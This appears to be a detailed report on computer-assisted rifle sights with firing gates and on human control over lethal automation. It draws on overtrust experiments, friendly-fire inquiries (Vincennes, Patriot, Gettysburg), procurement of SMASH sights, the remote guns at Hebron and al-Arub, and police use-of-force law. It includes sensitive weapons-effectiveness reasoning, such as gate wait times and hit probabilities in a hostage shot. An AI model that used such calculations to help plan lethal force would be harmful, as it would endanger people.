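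Soldiers with real weapons make such mistakes more often when they are mentally tired. *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* describes an experiment in which soldiers at an Army range fired carbines at silhouettes 25, 50 and 100 m away, after either a demanding attention test or a 49-minute film about trains. They made worse decisions after the test. A sentry who has watched an empty sky for hours may be similarly tired when a drone appears.

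A held trigger could help with this kind of mistake. If an unsteady shooter squeezes at the wrong person, realises it at once and needs 0.4 s to let go, he has an 88% chance of preventing the shot in the model, whereas an ordinary rifle would already have fired. A shooter whose aim scatters by only 0.4 mrad would have a 4% chance, so the held trigger mostly helps people who cannot hold the weapon still.

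None of these experiments used a held trigger with a firing gate. The reaction times probably transfer fairly well to such a weapon, because people need time to see and react, whatever they are holding. The error rates transfer less well, since they depend on how often a friend appears, how clearly he can be recognised and how much attention the shooter has to give to the sight.

### Changing a decision on a machine's advice

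A sight that suggests targets can affect the decision to fire before any race between firing and stopping begins. A simple example is a rifle-mounted friend-or-foe aid, which sends out a query that equipment carried by friendly soldiers answers automatically. If nothing answers, the aid reports "unknown", which may mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose equipment has failed. In a 2009 laboratory simulation, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found that people relied on the "unknown" report more appropriately when they knew how often it was right. A soldier in the field may not know that figure, which would change with the number of friends and civilians nearby.

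*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) examined what people do when they have no way to judge the advice. Volunteers took part in a simulated drone mission over 12 places. At each place they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 s apiece, each marked "enemy" or "civilian ally". One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the volunteers had to remember which kind it was and rate their confidence. A robot then gave its opinion, and the volunteers could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

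The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with the volunteer half the time, whether the volunteer was right or wrong. It had described itself as fallible and told volunteers that the decisions were theirs. The researchers had also shown volunteers pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
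|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72% | 65% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed the decision on force when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

In the online experiment, people were less accurate after the robot disagreed with them than if they had tossed a coin. When the robot agreed, they kept their answer about 98% of the time, so the average loss of accuracy over all trials would be roughly half the figure in the last row.

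The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the laboratory, volunteers followed a life-sized robot in the room about as much as a projected one. Online, people changed their identifications in 68% of disagreements with a humanoid robot and 65% of those with a plain machine that answered in a text box. A rifle sight would therefore not need a face or a voice for people to defer to it.

It is debatable how foolish these volunteers were to defer to the robot. They were only about 55% confident to begin with, never learned whether an answer was right, and in the online experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Deferring to it would be sensible if it were more capable, but they had no evidence that it was, and the robot had warned them that it could be wrong. Holbrook and colleagues add that the task was unlike real military identification and that experiments with trained people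 should come next.

Volunteers were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", so bad advice to attack might do less harm than these averages suggest. But the volunteers knew that nobody would die, and soldiers who fear an attack may change to "enemy" more readily than to "civilian".

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in military dilemmas, is more reassuring. Participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and nobody who had the robot adviser reported following it blindly. The two findings are compatible because the field study asked people to explain their views on moral questions, while Holbrook's team counted what people did after a hard memory test. A soldier might reject a computer's advice about whether killing someone is justified and still accept its identification of that person as carrying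 a rifle.

More time to reconsider a shot does not always help. In 2004 Mary Cummings discussed missiles that an operator can redirect after launch, which allows much more time to reconsider than any rifle does. She found that operators could still be too ready to accept a computer's single recommendation when it was wrong. An operator who assumes the computer has already checked the target may not use the extra time to check it again.

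A sight that suggests targets may be more influential than Holbrook's robot because of when the suggestion appears. His volunteers committed to an answer before they heard the advice, whereas a soldier whose sight draws a box around a person sees the suggestion first and may never form a separate opinion. Holbrook's team propose making people think for a set period before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced excessive trust. A sight could draw its boxes only when a soldier asked for them, but against a fast drone the extra step would take time he may not have.

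Even a sight that does not suggest targets can mislead a shooter, because "locked" is easy to misread. The shooter may take a steady box and a good ballistic solution to mean that the computer has confirmed the target's identity, but a firing gate does not check identity.

### Feeling in control and having an effect

The White Feather snipers disliked giving up the timing of the shot, even though they still pulled the trigger. A flight simulator experiment suggests that this was more than stubbornness. People usually feel that the time between an action and its result is shorter when the action was their own, an effect called intentional binding. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used this effect in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* to measure how much control people felt they had over a partly automated aircraft.

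Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert pilots, had to steer around other aircraft. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. At the next level the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also set it, so participants only pressed the button. At the highest level the computer did everything. A message 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 s later showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated the delay each time and, after each block of trials, rated how strongly they had caused the result.

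With each increase in automation, participants judged the delays to be longer and rated their own part in the result as smaller. At the third level, which is the most relevant to a rifle, participants still had to press the button for anything to happen, but they felt less responsible than when they had also chosen the heading. A soldier who accepts a target that the sight has selected may also feel less responsible, even though he alone pulls the trigger.

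At the shortest delay, the level of automation had no significant effect on the estimates. The mean wait with a steady rifle is even shorter, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the same distortion of time there. Participants gave only one rating for each level of automation, covering all three delays, so the ratings cannot be separated by delay. The experiment also had only thirteen participants, although the differences between the levels were large. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (2023) extends this work to the effect of the assistance's reliability.

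A feeling of control can be mistaken, and Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer therefore tried to measure the operator's actual effect. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, consider a weapon that labels each object "target" or "not a target" and leaves the final decision to a person. They define the person's share of causal responsibility as

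Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the outcome (whether the weapon engages the object) and *Y* is the machine's label. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an outcome with probability *p*, it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome once the label is known. The person's share is zero if the label always predicts the outcome and 100% if the label doesn't help predict it.

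Suppose the machine labels 20 objects out of 100 as targets. The operator engages 18 of them, and also 2 of the 80 that the machine rejected. He engages 20% of the objects, so *H*(*Z*) is 0.72 bits. Given the label, the remaining uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.17, or about 0.23 bits. His share is 0.23 / 0.72, or about 32%, although he makes the final decision on every object.

Douer and Meyer then calculate how a perfectly rational operator would use the machine. In their main example, one object in five is a target, and the operator and the machine attach the same values to right and wrong decisions. The person's share falls below 20% if the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero if the machine is more than three times as good. When both are equally good, the share is between 40% and 80%, and is higher if both are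 poor, because the machine's label then adds little.

The share can rise again if the operator and the designers disagree about how serious different mistakes are. An operator who considers hitting a civilian far worse than the designers did will overrule the machine more often, even if it is more accurate than he is.

The formula measures how much difference a person makes, which is not always what people mean by responsibility. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%, while a conscientious operator who checked every object himself and always reached the same answer as an excellent machine would score zero. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from moral and legal responsibility. They warn that a person who must approve each attack can still have very little effect on who is attacked, and this warning does not depend on such extreme cases.

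For a rifle with a held trigger, the score depends on which outcome *Z* describes. If *Z* is whether a particular person gets shot, the shooter's share is close to 100%, provided he finds and designates the target without suggestions. If *Z* is the instant of the shot, much of it depends on the gate and the random sway of the weapon. A sight that suggests targets could also reduce the shooter's share of the first outcome.

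Douer and Meyer also leave time out of the model, so a weapon that waits for approval and one that attacks unless a person objects can receive the same score. In practice, an operator may have several minutes to approve an attack but only half a second to object to one.

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch organisation TNO argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) that human control is meaningful only if the person has enough time to understand the situation and decide. They distinguish between control in advance and control at the moment a moral problem arises. Control in advance allows more thought but uses older information, so they recommend making decisions early where possible and keeping a way to adjust them later.

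Designating a target is advance control in this sense, and releasing the trigger is the later adjustment. An unsteady shooter can often release the trigger in time to stop the shot, but an expert almost never can.

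## Military use and accident inquiries

In 2026 the US Army, Navy and Marine Corps all ordered Smart Shooter's SMASH rifle sight, mainly for shooting down small drones. The contracts show how widely the sight has been adopted, but they don't record how often soldiers change their minds while holding the trigger. There are better records of people reconsidering a target, or failing to, in air defence, where inquiries have reconstructed several mistaken attacks in detail.

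### Who has bought SMASH

Schogol describes the Army's order, and a company announcement published by sUAS News, *Smart Shooter Receives Follow-on U.S. Marine Corps Contract* (2026), lists several others. The largest agreement is with Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones. *Smart Shooter secures counter-UAS contract from JIATF-401* (Swagath, 2026) reports that this agreement allows orders of up to $150 million.

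| Reported in 2026 | Buyer | Value | Quantity or delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Task Force 401 | $6.1 million (Schogol) or about $2.4 million (the company) | Just over 200 sights |
| May | Army | $10.7 million, including support | Quantity not given, delivery July to September |
| June | Navy | About $1.8 million | Not given |
| June | Marine Corps | $3.4 million, or about $5.8 million with options | Almost all by the end of 2026 |
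| October | Task Force 401 | Up to $150 million | A ceiling on orders |

The two values for March work out to about $30,000 or $12,000 a sight, if both cover the same 200 sights. At prices in that range, the Army could buy between 350 and 900 sights with its money, or fewer if much of it goes to support. The October ceiling is about eight times the combined total of the company's figures for the other four contracts, but the task force does not have to spend it all.

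The March order was for troops in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. BGR also mentions photographs of marines training with the sight aboard the USS Portland. Smart Shooter names Israel, Britain and Germany among its other users. None of these accounts describes a shot in combat, at a drone or at a person, although the sight can also track targets on the ground. American special operations forces tested it in Syria, according to a report that Schogol links to, but such a test need not involve firing at an enemy. Soldiers may have used the sight to fire at people without any army saying so publicly.

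The Army plans to use larger weapons against distant drones and have soldiers with rifles shoot at any that get through, so those soldiers have the least time to react. A drone flying at 15 m/s crosses the sight's 100 m daytime range in less than seven seconds. In that time the soldier has to identify the drone, lock onto it, pull the trigger and wait for the gate. The wait alone takes the unsteady shooter in the rifle model 3.3 seconds on average.

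The contract announcements do not mention refused shots, aborts or wrong designations, but the Pentagon does want some refusals recorded. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in a memo of 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to log any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The order covers official permissions, so the log would not include a soldier who let go of the trigger because he recognised a friendly drone.

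### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off and climbed towards it.

Aegis tracked the aircraft correctly. Its recordings showed a steady climb, and according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, the airliner's transponder was sending the code of a commercial flight. Some of the crew nevertheless believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them. One operator had reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and others wrongly reported that the airliner was descending. The display gave altitude as a number, so an operator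 had to compare successive readings to tell a climb from a dive.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent part of that time letting the aircraft come closer than the 20 nautical miles at which he had first meant to engage it. American ships also sent radio warnings, but the Naval Institute's study finds only one that the pilot could not have mistaken for a warning to another aircraft. The frigate Sides sent it 40 seconds before Vincennes fired. The airliner was covering about six miles a minute, so it flew only another four miles in that time. The pilot may not have been listening to that frequency.

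Several people could have stopped the attack. An officer on Vincennes called out that the aircraft might be civilian, and the captain acknowledged the warning but did not change his mind. The captain of Sides later wrote that he had judged the aircraft harmless but had assumed that the crew of Vincennes knew more than he did. The crew had told the regional commander that they intended to fire, and he did not forbid it.

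The captain authorised the shot by turning a key. The computer neither selected the airliner as a target nor chose when to launch. By later accounts, an officer at the launch console then repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, which added several seconds. This was in effect a delay between consent and firing, like that of a rifle with a held trigger, but it made no difference because nobody in command learned anything new about the target in that time.

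### The Patriot shootings, 2003

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence system, classifies the objects its radar detects and can launch missiles either automatically or when an operator approves. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets in eleven days.

The first aircraft shot down was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew believed it was heading for them. The jet sent no reply to the battery's friend-or-foe query, probably because its identification equipment had lost power. The crew launched a missile, which killed both airmen.

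The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But a real anti-radiation missile might have killed them while they waited. They also had little chance to consult anyone else, because the battery's own communications equipment had not arrived and they could reach their headquarters only through another battery.

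On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which should have left people more time to reject a false alarm. By the usual account, the computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready. One battery was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as its launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to.

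That officer seems to have thought he was preparing for a decision he could still make. A TrackingPoint shooter who forgot his rifle was in Suppressive mode could make a similar mistake. An operator cannot use the time before a shot if he does not know the wait has started or which act will end it. The accounts of the F/A-18 shooting do not reliably establish how many seconds passed between the order and the launch, but the battalion officer had no separate firing order left to withhold.

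In 2005 a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and recommended more operator involvement. It counted nine enemy missile attacks amid about 41,000 allied flights. With so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate classifier raises a troubling number of false alarms. If Patriot had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. Nearly a third of all alarms would have been false, and a crew that trusted every alarm would sometimes have fired at its own side.

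### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile destroyed it. Another missile narrowly missed the second jet, which landed safely. The carrier's group had attacked the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement, a few hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles.

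The Navy released a redacted inquiry in December 2025, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes its findings about the equipment. The ship's identification friend or foe system (IFF) had been failing intermittently, as had Link 16, the network through which aircraft report their identity and position. The people on watch did not know the IFF was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shooting.

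Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the ship's system listed the two jets as "unknown". The crew then mistook them for anti-ship missiles. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain of three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that during an attack such ships must shoot down anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

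Eyer wrote before the Navy released its inquiry and relied on unnamed sources. He also describes an identity check that the rifles in this field lack. Before any launch, the system automatically queries the target, and it will not fire if it receives a valid friendly reply. It can still fire if it receives no reply, so the check protects a friendly aircraft only when the aircraft's reply gets through. Eyer says software faults were delaying some of the replies that night.

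The ship fired at the second jet 92 seconds after the first, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). People who knew about the first launch had a chance to prevent the second, and some tried. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed that something identified as a missile was showing as a friendly track. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. According to Air Force Times, the strike group's watch officer did not give an order to hold fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, about three times the gap between the launches.

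Accounts differ on what saved the second jet. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025) reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact, while The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile deactivated. The jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out and watched it pass one or two plane-lengths behind them as the pilot used his afterburners to get away. Their account also fits an ordinary miss. If the ship did stop the missile, the ship's crew withdrew consent after launch, which a rifleman cannot do after firing.

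Gettysburg was close to firing at a third jet when someone aboard yelled "abort" and stopped the attack, according to WHRO. This is the only clear case in the three inquiries of a person stopping an attack on a friendly target before launch. It is unclear from the Navy's public findings how many seconds remained or what made that person realise the mistake. By then the crew had more reason for doubt than before the first launch, so the episode is weak evidence that the same shout would have worked earlier.

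The inquiry found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, and it called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. It also found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. But Forces News cites a retired British naval officer who says crews in those waters may have less than 20 seconds to decide. Gettysburg's captain faced the risk that the next unknown track might be a real missile.

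Eyer's account suggests that the shooting was avoidable, although he thinks the software faults made it inevitable. One operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the ship lost track of it. Another had recognised the jet from its radar signals but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said on the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act. If Eyer's sources are right, several people knew enough to stop the first shot, but the information didn't reach the captain in time.

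### How much control the operators had

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that such accidents belong to a pattern. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied failures including Vincennes and the Patriot shootings. As computers took over more tasks, they write, operators moved from active control to passive supervision and ended up with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator may still have the authority to refuse an attack but lack the time or understanding to judge whether to use it.

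More broadly, they worry that this role has come to seem normal. Governments treat air-defence systems as acceptable because people supervise them and use them within strict limits. Bode and Watts reply that such supervision sets a low standard, which armies may carry over to newer weapons without openly deciding to. Their own summary, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems in 2050*, limits the claim to "some conditions", which matters because the three cases differ a good deal.

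Under one proposed standard, an operator needs to understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, and to understand the situation around him. He also needs to be able to question the computer's proposals and to abort. By that standard, Gettysburg's crew were in a poor position even though they were at the controls, because they did not know that the IFF had failed. The Tornado case also supports the argument, because the computer supplied the wrong classification and the firing crew had only one minute to question it.

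The Vincennes case fits less well, because Aegis had the right altitude and the crew misread or misreported it. A computer that compared the crew's reports with its own data could have warned the captain that the supposed attacker was climbing. Bode and Watts can answer that the crew's trouble using correct data under pressure is what they mean by an impossibly complex role. That is a fair point about the crew, but it also supports giving them more help from the computer.

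Those who favour better automation can make a similar case about Gettysburg. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shooting to poor joint training and a lack of both cohesion across the group and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up insistently when a superior is making a mistake. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. According to WHRO, some of those on watch had been on duty for more than nine hours. None of these problems is a reason to reduce automation. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF problem that it also found on other ships. A working IFF would probably have prevented the shooting whether or not anyone had spoken up.

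So far, better equipment has not removed the problem. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* points out that Gettysburg attacked friendly aircraft even though its sensors and version of Aegis were far more advanced than those Vincennes had in 1988. Better identification should make such mistakes rarer, but a crew that seldom sees the system fail has less practice in noticing when it does. *Stress of Houthi Combat* reports that the inquiry faulted sailors for poor training and relying too much on technology that had been giving trouble. Laboratory volunteers deferred even to a robot that gave random advice, so it is not surprising that sailors trusted a system that had usually been right.

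The two positions therefore differ less than they appear to. Repairing the IFF deals with the cause of one accident, while the conditions Bode and Watts propose are meant for faults that nobody has found yet. Bode and Watts accept that operators need rigorous training but deny that training alone is enough. The Gettysburg inquiry gives them some support, because the accident happened even though the Navy had certified the strike group as ready to deploy.

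The three inquiries can show how control fails, but not how often. Navies and armies investigate shoot-downs, but they usually don't investigate when a crew recognises a friendly jet and holds fire. Air Force Times reported that the Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and crews must have correctly spared many friendly aircraft in that period. The abort on Gettysburg became public only because the ship had already fired at two other jets.

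A missile crew is also a poor stand-in for a rifleman. The crew sees symbols on a screen, while the rifleman usually sees the target. Crews had a minute or more to decide in the cases where the time was measured, and several people could have objected. A soldier holding the trigger can stop the shot by letting go, without persuading anyone else, but he may have only a fraction of a second. If a comrade spots the mistake first, passing on the warning might add one second to the 0.4 seconds the shooter needs to let go. With that delay, the weapon in the rifle model would fire first about 35% of the time for the unsteady shooter, and about 83% of the time if his aim were twice as steady.

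## Police and crowd-control use

The delay between holding the trigger and the shot matters more in police work than in war. A police officer may shoot only while somebody poses a grave danger, which can end in less than a second if that person drops a gun. Soldiers may usually attack an enemy fighter even when he is not threatening anyone. Companies have marketed weapons with computer-assisted fire control to police since 2013, but the best-documented use against civilians is by an army.

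### What companies have offered the police

TrackingPoint advertised its rifle to police in its first year of sales, through a listing on the trade site Officer.com. The listing, *Precision-Guided Firearm (PGF) System*, describes a trigger that grows heavier when the aim is off and so pushes back against the shooter's finger. The text addresses hunters, competitive shooters and soldiers, without mentioning police work. Its main claim, that a novice can hit targets at up to 1,200 yards, is of little use to a police sniper, whose typical shot is under 100 yards according to Salseda (2013), in *Will LE Adopt the 'Smart' Rifle?*

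Salseda, a retired police sergeant, asked members of American SWAT teams, which handle sieges and armed suspects, what they thought of the rifle, and they answered "Maybe" and "We'll see". They wondered whether it would survive hard use and whether it was worth at least $22,500, when a fully equipped police sniper's rifle cost $5,000 to $7,000. Salseda thought it might be useful in hostage cases, where a miss can be disastrous, but he did not report any police department buying one.

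He also noted that the rifle could record everything on its display. Since the aiming cross on the early rifles turned red when the shooter squeezed the trigger, a recording should show how long an officer had held the trigger before the rifle fired. An investigator could then check whether the officer had time to release it.

On its web page for law enforcement, Smart Shooter claims that its sights ensure "that innocent civilians are not accidentally getting hit". The company also offers software for less-lethal weapons, but it names no police customer. The clearest sign of a police buyer is in The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter aims to shoot Hezbollah drones out of the sky*, which reports that the company has supplied the Israeli army and police for several years. The newspaper does not report how many sights the company supplied or how the police use them.

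Drones give the company another way into the police market. Spartanat's promotional article *Drone defense for the police* (2025) recommends SMASH to German police for use against drones that spy, cause disruption or carry dangerous loads. Officers protecting a stadium or a parade would have to fire steeply upwards with people all around them. The article acknowledges that police find such angles hard to practise, and advertises training that includes judging where a drone will crash. It also mentions plastic bullets and other shorter-range ammunition, which would reduce the danger to people further away. The claimed improvement, from under 20% hits to over 80%, matches the maker's brochure and is not independent evidence of police results.

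One product in the article, a remote station, locks onto a target itself and requires the operator only to confirm the shot. That may be reasonable when the target is a drone alone in the sky. If police used the same station on a street, the computer would select a person as the target and the officer would decide whether to approve the shot.

Police agencies in the United States could eventually receive SMASH sights through the $150 million agreement. ynet's *עסקת ענק לחברה ביטחונית מישראל* reports that the task force behind the agreement combines the armed services with federal law-enforcement bodies and covers drone threats at home and abroad. The article mentions no order for police.

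### The guns at Hebron and al-Arub

In 2022 the Israeli army installed a remote-controlled Smart Shooter station above a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, a newspaper report republished by AURDIP, describes a busy area where Palestinians and soldiers had often clashed. The station could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said it would use only sponge-tipped bullets during the trial and would not fire live rounds.

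The army soon had similar guns at a second site. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) describes two turrets on a guard tower above the al-Arub refugee camp. Witnesses said the turrets fired tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets at young people throwing stones and firebombs at soldiers, and residents said the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. Neither report describes the Hebron station firing.

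Soldiers inside the tower operated the guns and fired at selected targets by pressing a button. Michal Mor, Smart Shooter's chief executive, told reporters that a person always chose the target and the ammunition. She said soldiers could follow particular people in a crowd and lock the turret onto specific parts of the body. The weapon fired only after the software assessed factors such as distance, wind and speed. This seems to describe a firing gate with a button in place of a trigger. It is unclear from her account whether the soldier had to keep the button pressed, and therefore whether letting go would have stopped the shot.

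The army argued that the system reduced the risk to soldiers and made them easier to supervise. The claim about supervision has some merit, since a supervisor can stand beside the operator and watch the same screen. The army also said that soldiers could aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body and avoid hitting bystanders. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who studies military technology, agreed that better aim and the absence of emotion could reduce violence, but worried that, without international rules, such systems would eventually use deadly force.

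Better aim makes little difference with tear gas, which spreads through streets and houses wherever the canister lands. A shopkeeper in al-Arub said people there had learned not to open a window or door.

Aim matters a great deal with sponge-tipped bullets, which can cause extreme pain and even kill, according to Dror Sadot of the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem. But the bullets are slow. One averaging 80 m/s would take about 0.6 s to travel 50 m. The computer can allow for a person who keeps walking in a straight line during that time, but it cannot predict a sudden crouch, which could bring his head to where his hip was when the gun fired. Locking onto a leg therefore reduces the danger but does not remove it.

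Residents of al-Arub also complained that the guns fired without warning. A 19-year-old student described them as "even faster than the soldiers". In Hebron, the Palestinian activist Issa Amro warned that a malfunction could hurt many of the hundreds of people who passed through the checkpoint, and that someone might misuse or hack the gun. A TrackingPoint rifle was hacked in 2015, so his fear of hacking is reasonable, although nobody has shown that the Hebron gun had the same weakness.

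Amro also objected to the army testing a weapon on people who had no say. In ZNetwork's *Israel using Palestinians as lab rats with AI powered gun at checkpoint*, he said he was afraid every time he walked past the gun. That fear was a harm regardless of how accurate the gun was or whether it ever fired.

It is unclear what became of the Hebron station. In a long interview about the city in July 2026, *Hebron is the laboratory of control Israel is extending* (Bairat, 2026), Amro described Hebron's checkpoints, cameras and monitoring devices but did not mention the gun. The army may have removed the gun, or the subject may not have come up.

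The Israeli Defence Ministry has continued to buy remote stations from the company. According to Israel National News' *Smart Shooter to supply drone-intercept systems*, the ministry ordered SMASH Hopper stations, parts and services worth about 6.7 million shekels for the second half of 2026, with options that could raise the total to 14.6 million. The company recommends the Hopper for towns and borders, and for ground targets as well as drones. Lappin (2020) described the station at its launch that year as a 15 kg mount for an assault rifle. The technology therefore seems capable of firing live rounds, and the army's promise not to use them at Hebron seems to have been an ammunition rule that commanders could change.

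### When the law allows a police officer to shoot

A United Nations congress on crime adopted the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials in 1990. They are guidance, not a treaty, but human rights bodies use them to judge whether a police killing was arbitrary. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains that the principles limit the use of firearms mainly to responding to imminent threats of death or serious injury and to stopping people who present such a danger. Officers may intentionally kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

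The Basic Principles also require officers to identify themselves and give a clear warning, with enough time for the person to respond, unless this would be too dangerous or clearly pointless. If an officer holds down the trigger and then shouts "drop the gun", the weapon may fire while the person is obeying. For the warning to be useful, the officer must give the person time to respond before squeezing the trigger.

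American courts judge police use of force by the standard that the Supreme Court set out in Graham v. Connor in 1989. They ask whether the force was reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight, and they allow for the split-second judgments that police often have to make. For years, some lower courts looked only at the moment when the officer faced the threat.

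In Barnes v. Felix, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court held unanimously that courts judging a police shooting must look at all the circumstances, including what led up to it. Roberto Felix, a Texas officer, had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When the car began to move, Felix stepped onto its doorsill and about two seconds later fired the first of two shots, killing Barnes. The lower courts had considered only those two seconds. The justices left open whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him.

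In England and Wales, an officer may use force that is reasonable in the circumstances. In a criminal trial, the jury judges this on the facts as the officer honestly believed them to be, even if he was mistaken. A commander can authorise armed officers to deploy, but each officer remains responsible for every shot he fires. In 2005, a police marksman in London killed Azelle Rodney, firing eight shots in about two seconds. A public inquiry examined each shot separately and found no lawful justification for the killing. A jury later acquitted the officer of murder.

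All of these rules developed around weapons that fire when the officer pulls the trigger. Designating a target is not yet a use of force, although a court could treat it as evidence of what the officer intended. The delay between the trigger pull and the shot is a harder problem, because the officer may have had good grounds to shoot when pulling the trigger but none by the time the weapon fired.

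### The gunman behind a hostage

Smart Shooter advertises SMASH for shooting a gunman who is using a hostage as a shield. Suppose the gunman is 80 m away and the visible part of his head is a disc 8 cm across, which gives it a radius of 0.5 mrad. Suppose also that the police sniper has the expert's scatter from the rifle model, 0.4 mrad per axis, and that the ammunition adds another 0.1 mrad. If the sniper fired at a random moment, he would hit the gunman about 52% of the time, and some of his misses would hit the hostage. With a firing gate of 0.2 mrad radius, he would hit the gunman more than 99% of the time, after a mean wait of about 0.85 s.

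This is a strong argument for the gate, but it depends on how steadily the officer holds the rifle. A real sniper waits for a good sight picture instead of firing at random, and he usually rests the rifle on something. If that support reduces his scatter to 0.1 mrad, he hits more than 99% of the time without a gate. The device would help most when an officer has to shoot standing or after running up stairs.

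The gate could also help if the hostage moves, provided that the software tracks both her and the gunman. A head moving sideways at half a metre per second crosses the 8 cm gap in 0.16 s, before even an alert officer can begin to react. A computer that checked the line of fire every tenth of a second could block the shot in time. It could not stop a bullet already fired, which takes about 0.1 s to travel 80 m while the hostage moves another 5 cm. The sight is not advertised as able to detect a hostage in the way.

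The case against the gate is that it checks whether the rifle is aligned with the gunman, not whether he is still a threat, so it can still let the rifle fire after he has lowered his weapon. With the mean wait in this example, a sniper who needs 0.6 s to recognise the surrender and release the trigger has slightly less than an even chance of stopping the shot.

How the law would treat such a shot depends on when the gunman surrendered. If he surrendered before the sniper squeezed the trigger, and the sniper could see this, the later calculations make no difference, because the sniper consented to shooting a man who had given up.

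If the surrender came a full second before the discharge, an American court would probably ask whether a reasonable officer would have noticed it and released the trigger. After Barnes, the court could also examine why the officer squeezed the trigger so early and whether he knew how long the weapon might delay firing. Graham's allowance for split-second judgments might not help him much if he started holding the trigger before he needed to. That allowance is for people under pressure, and there is no obvious reason to extend it to a computer's timing of the shot.

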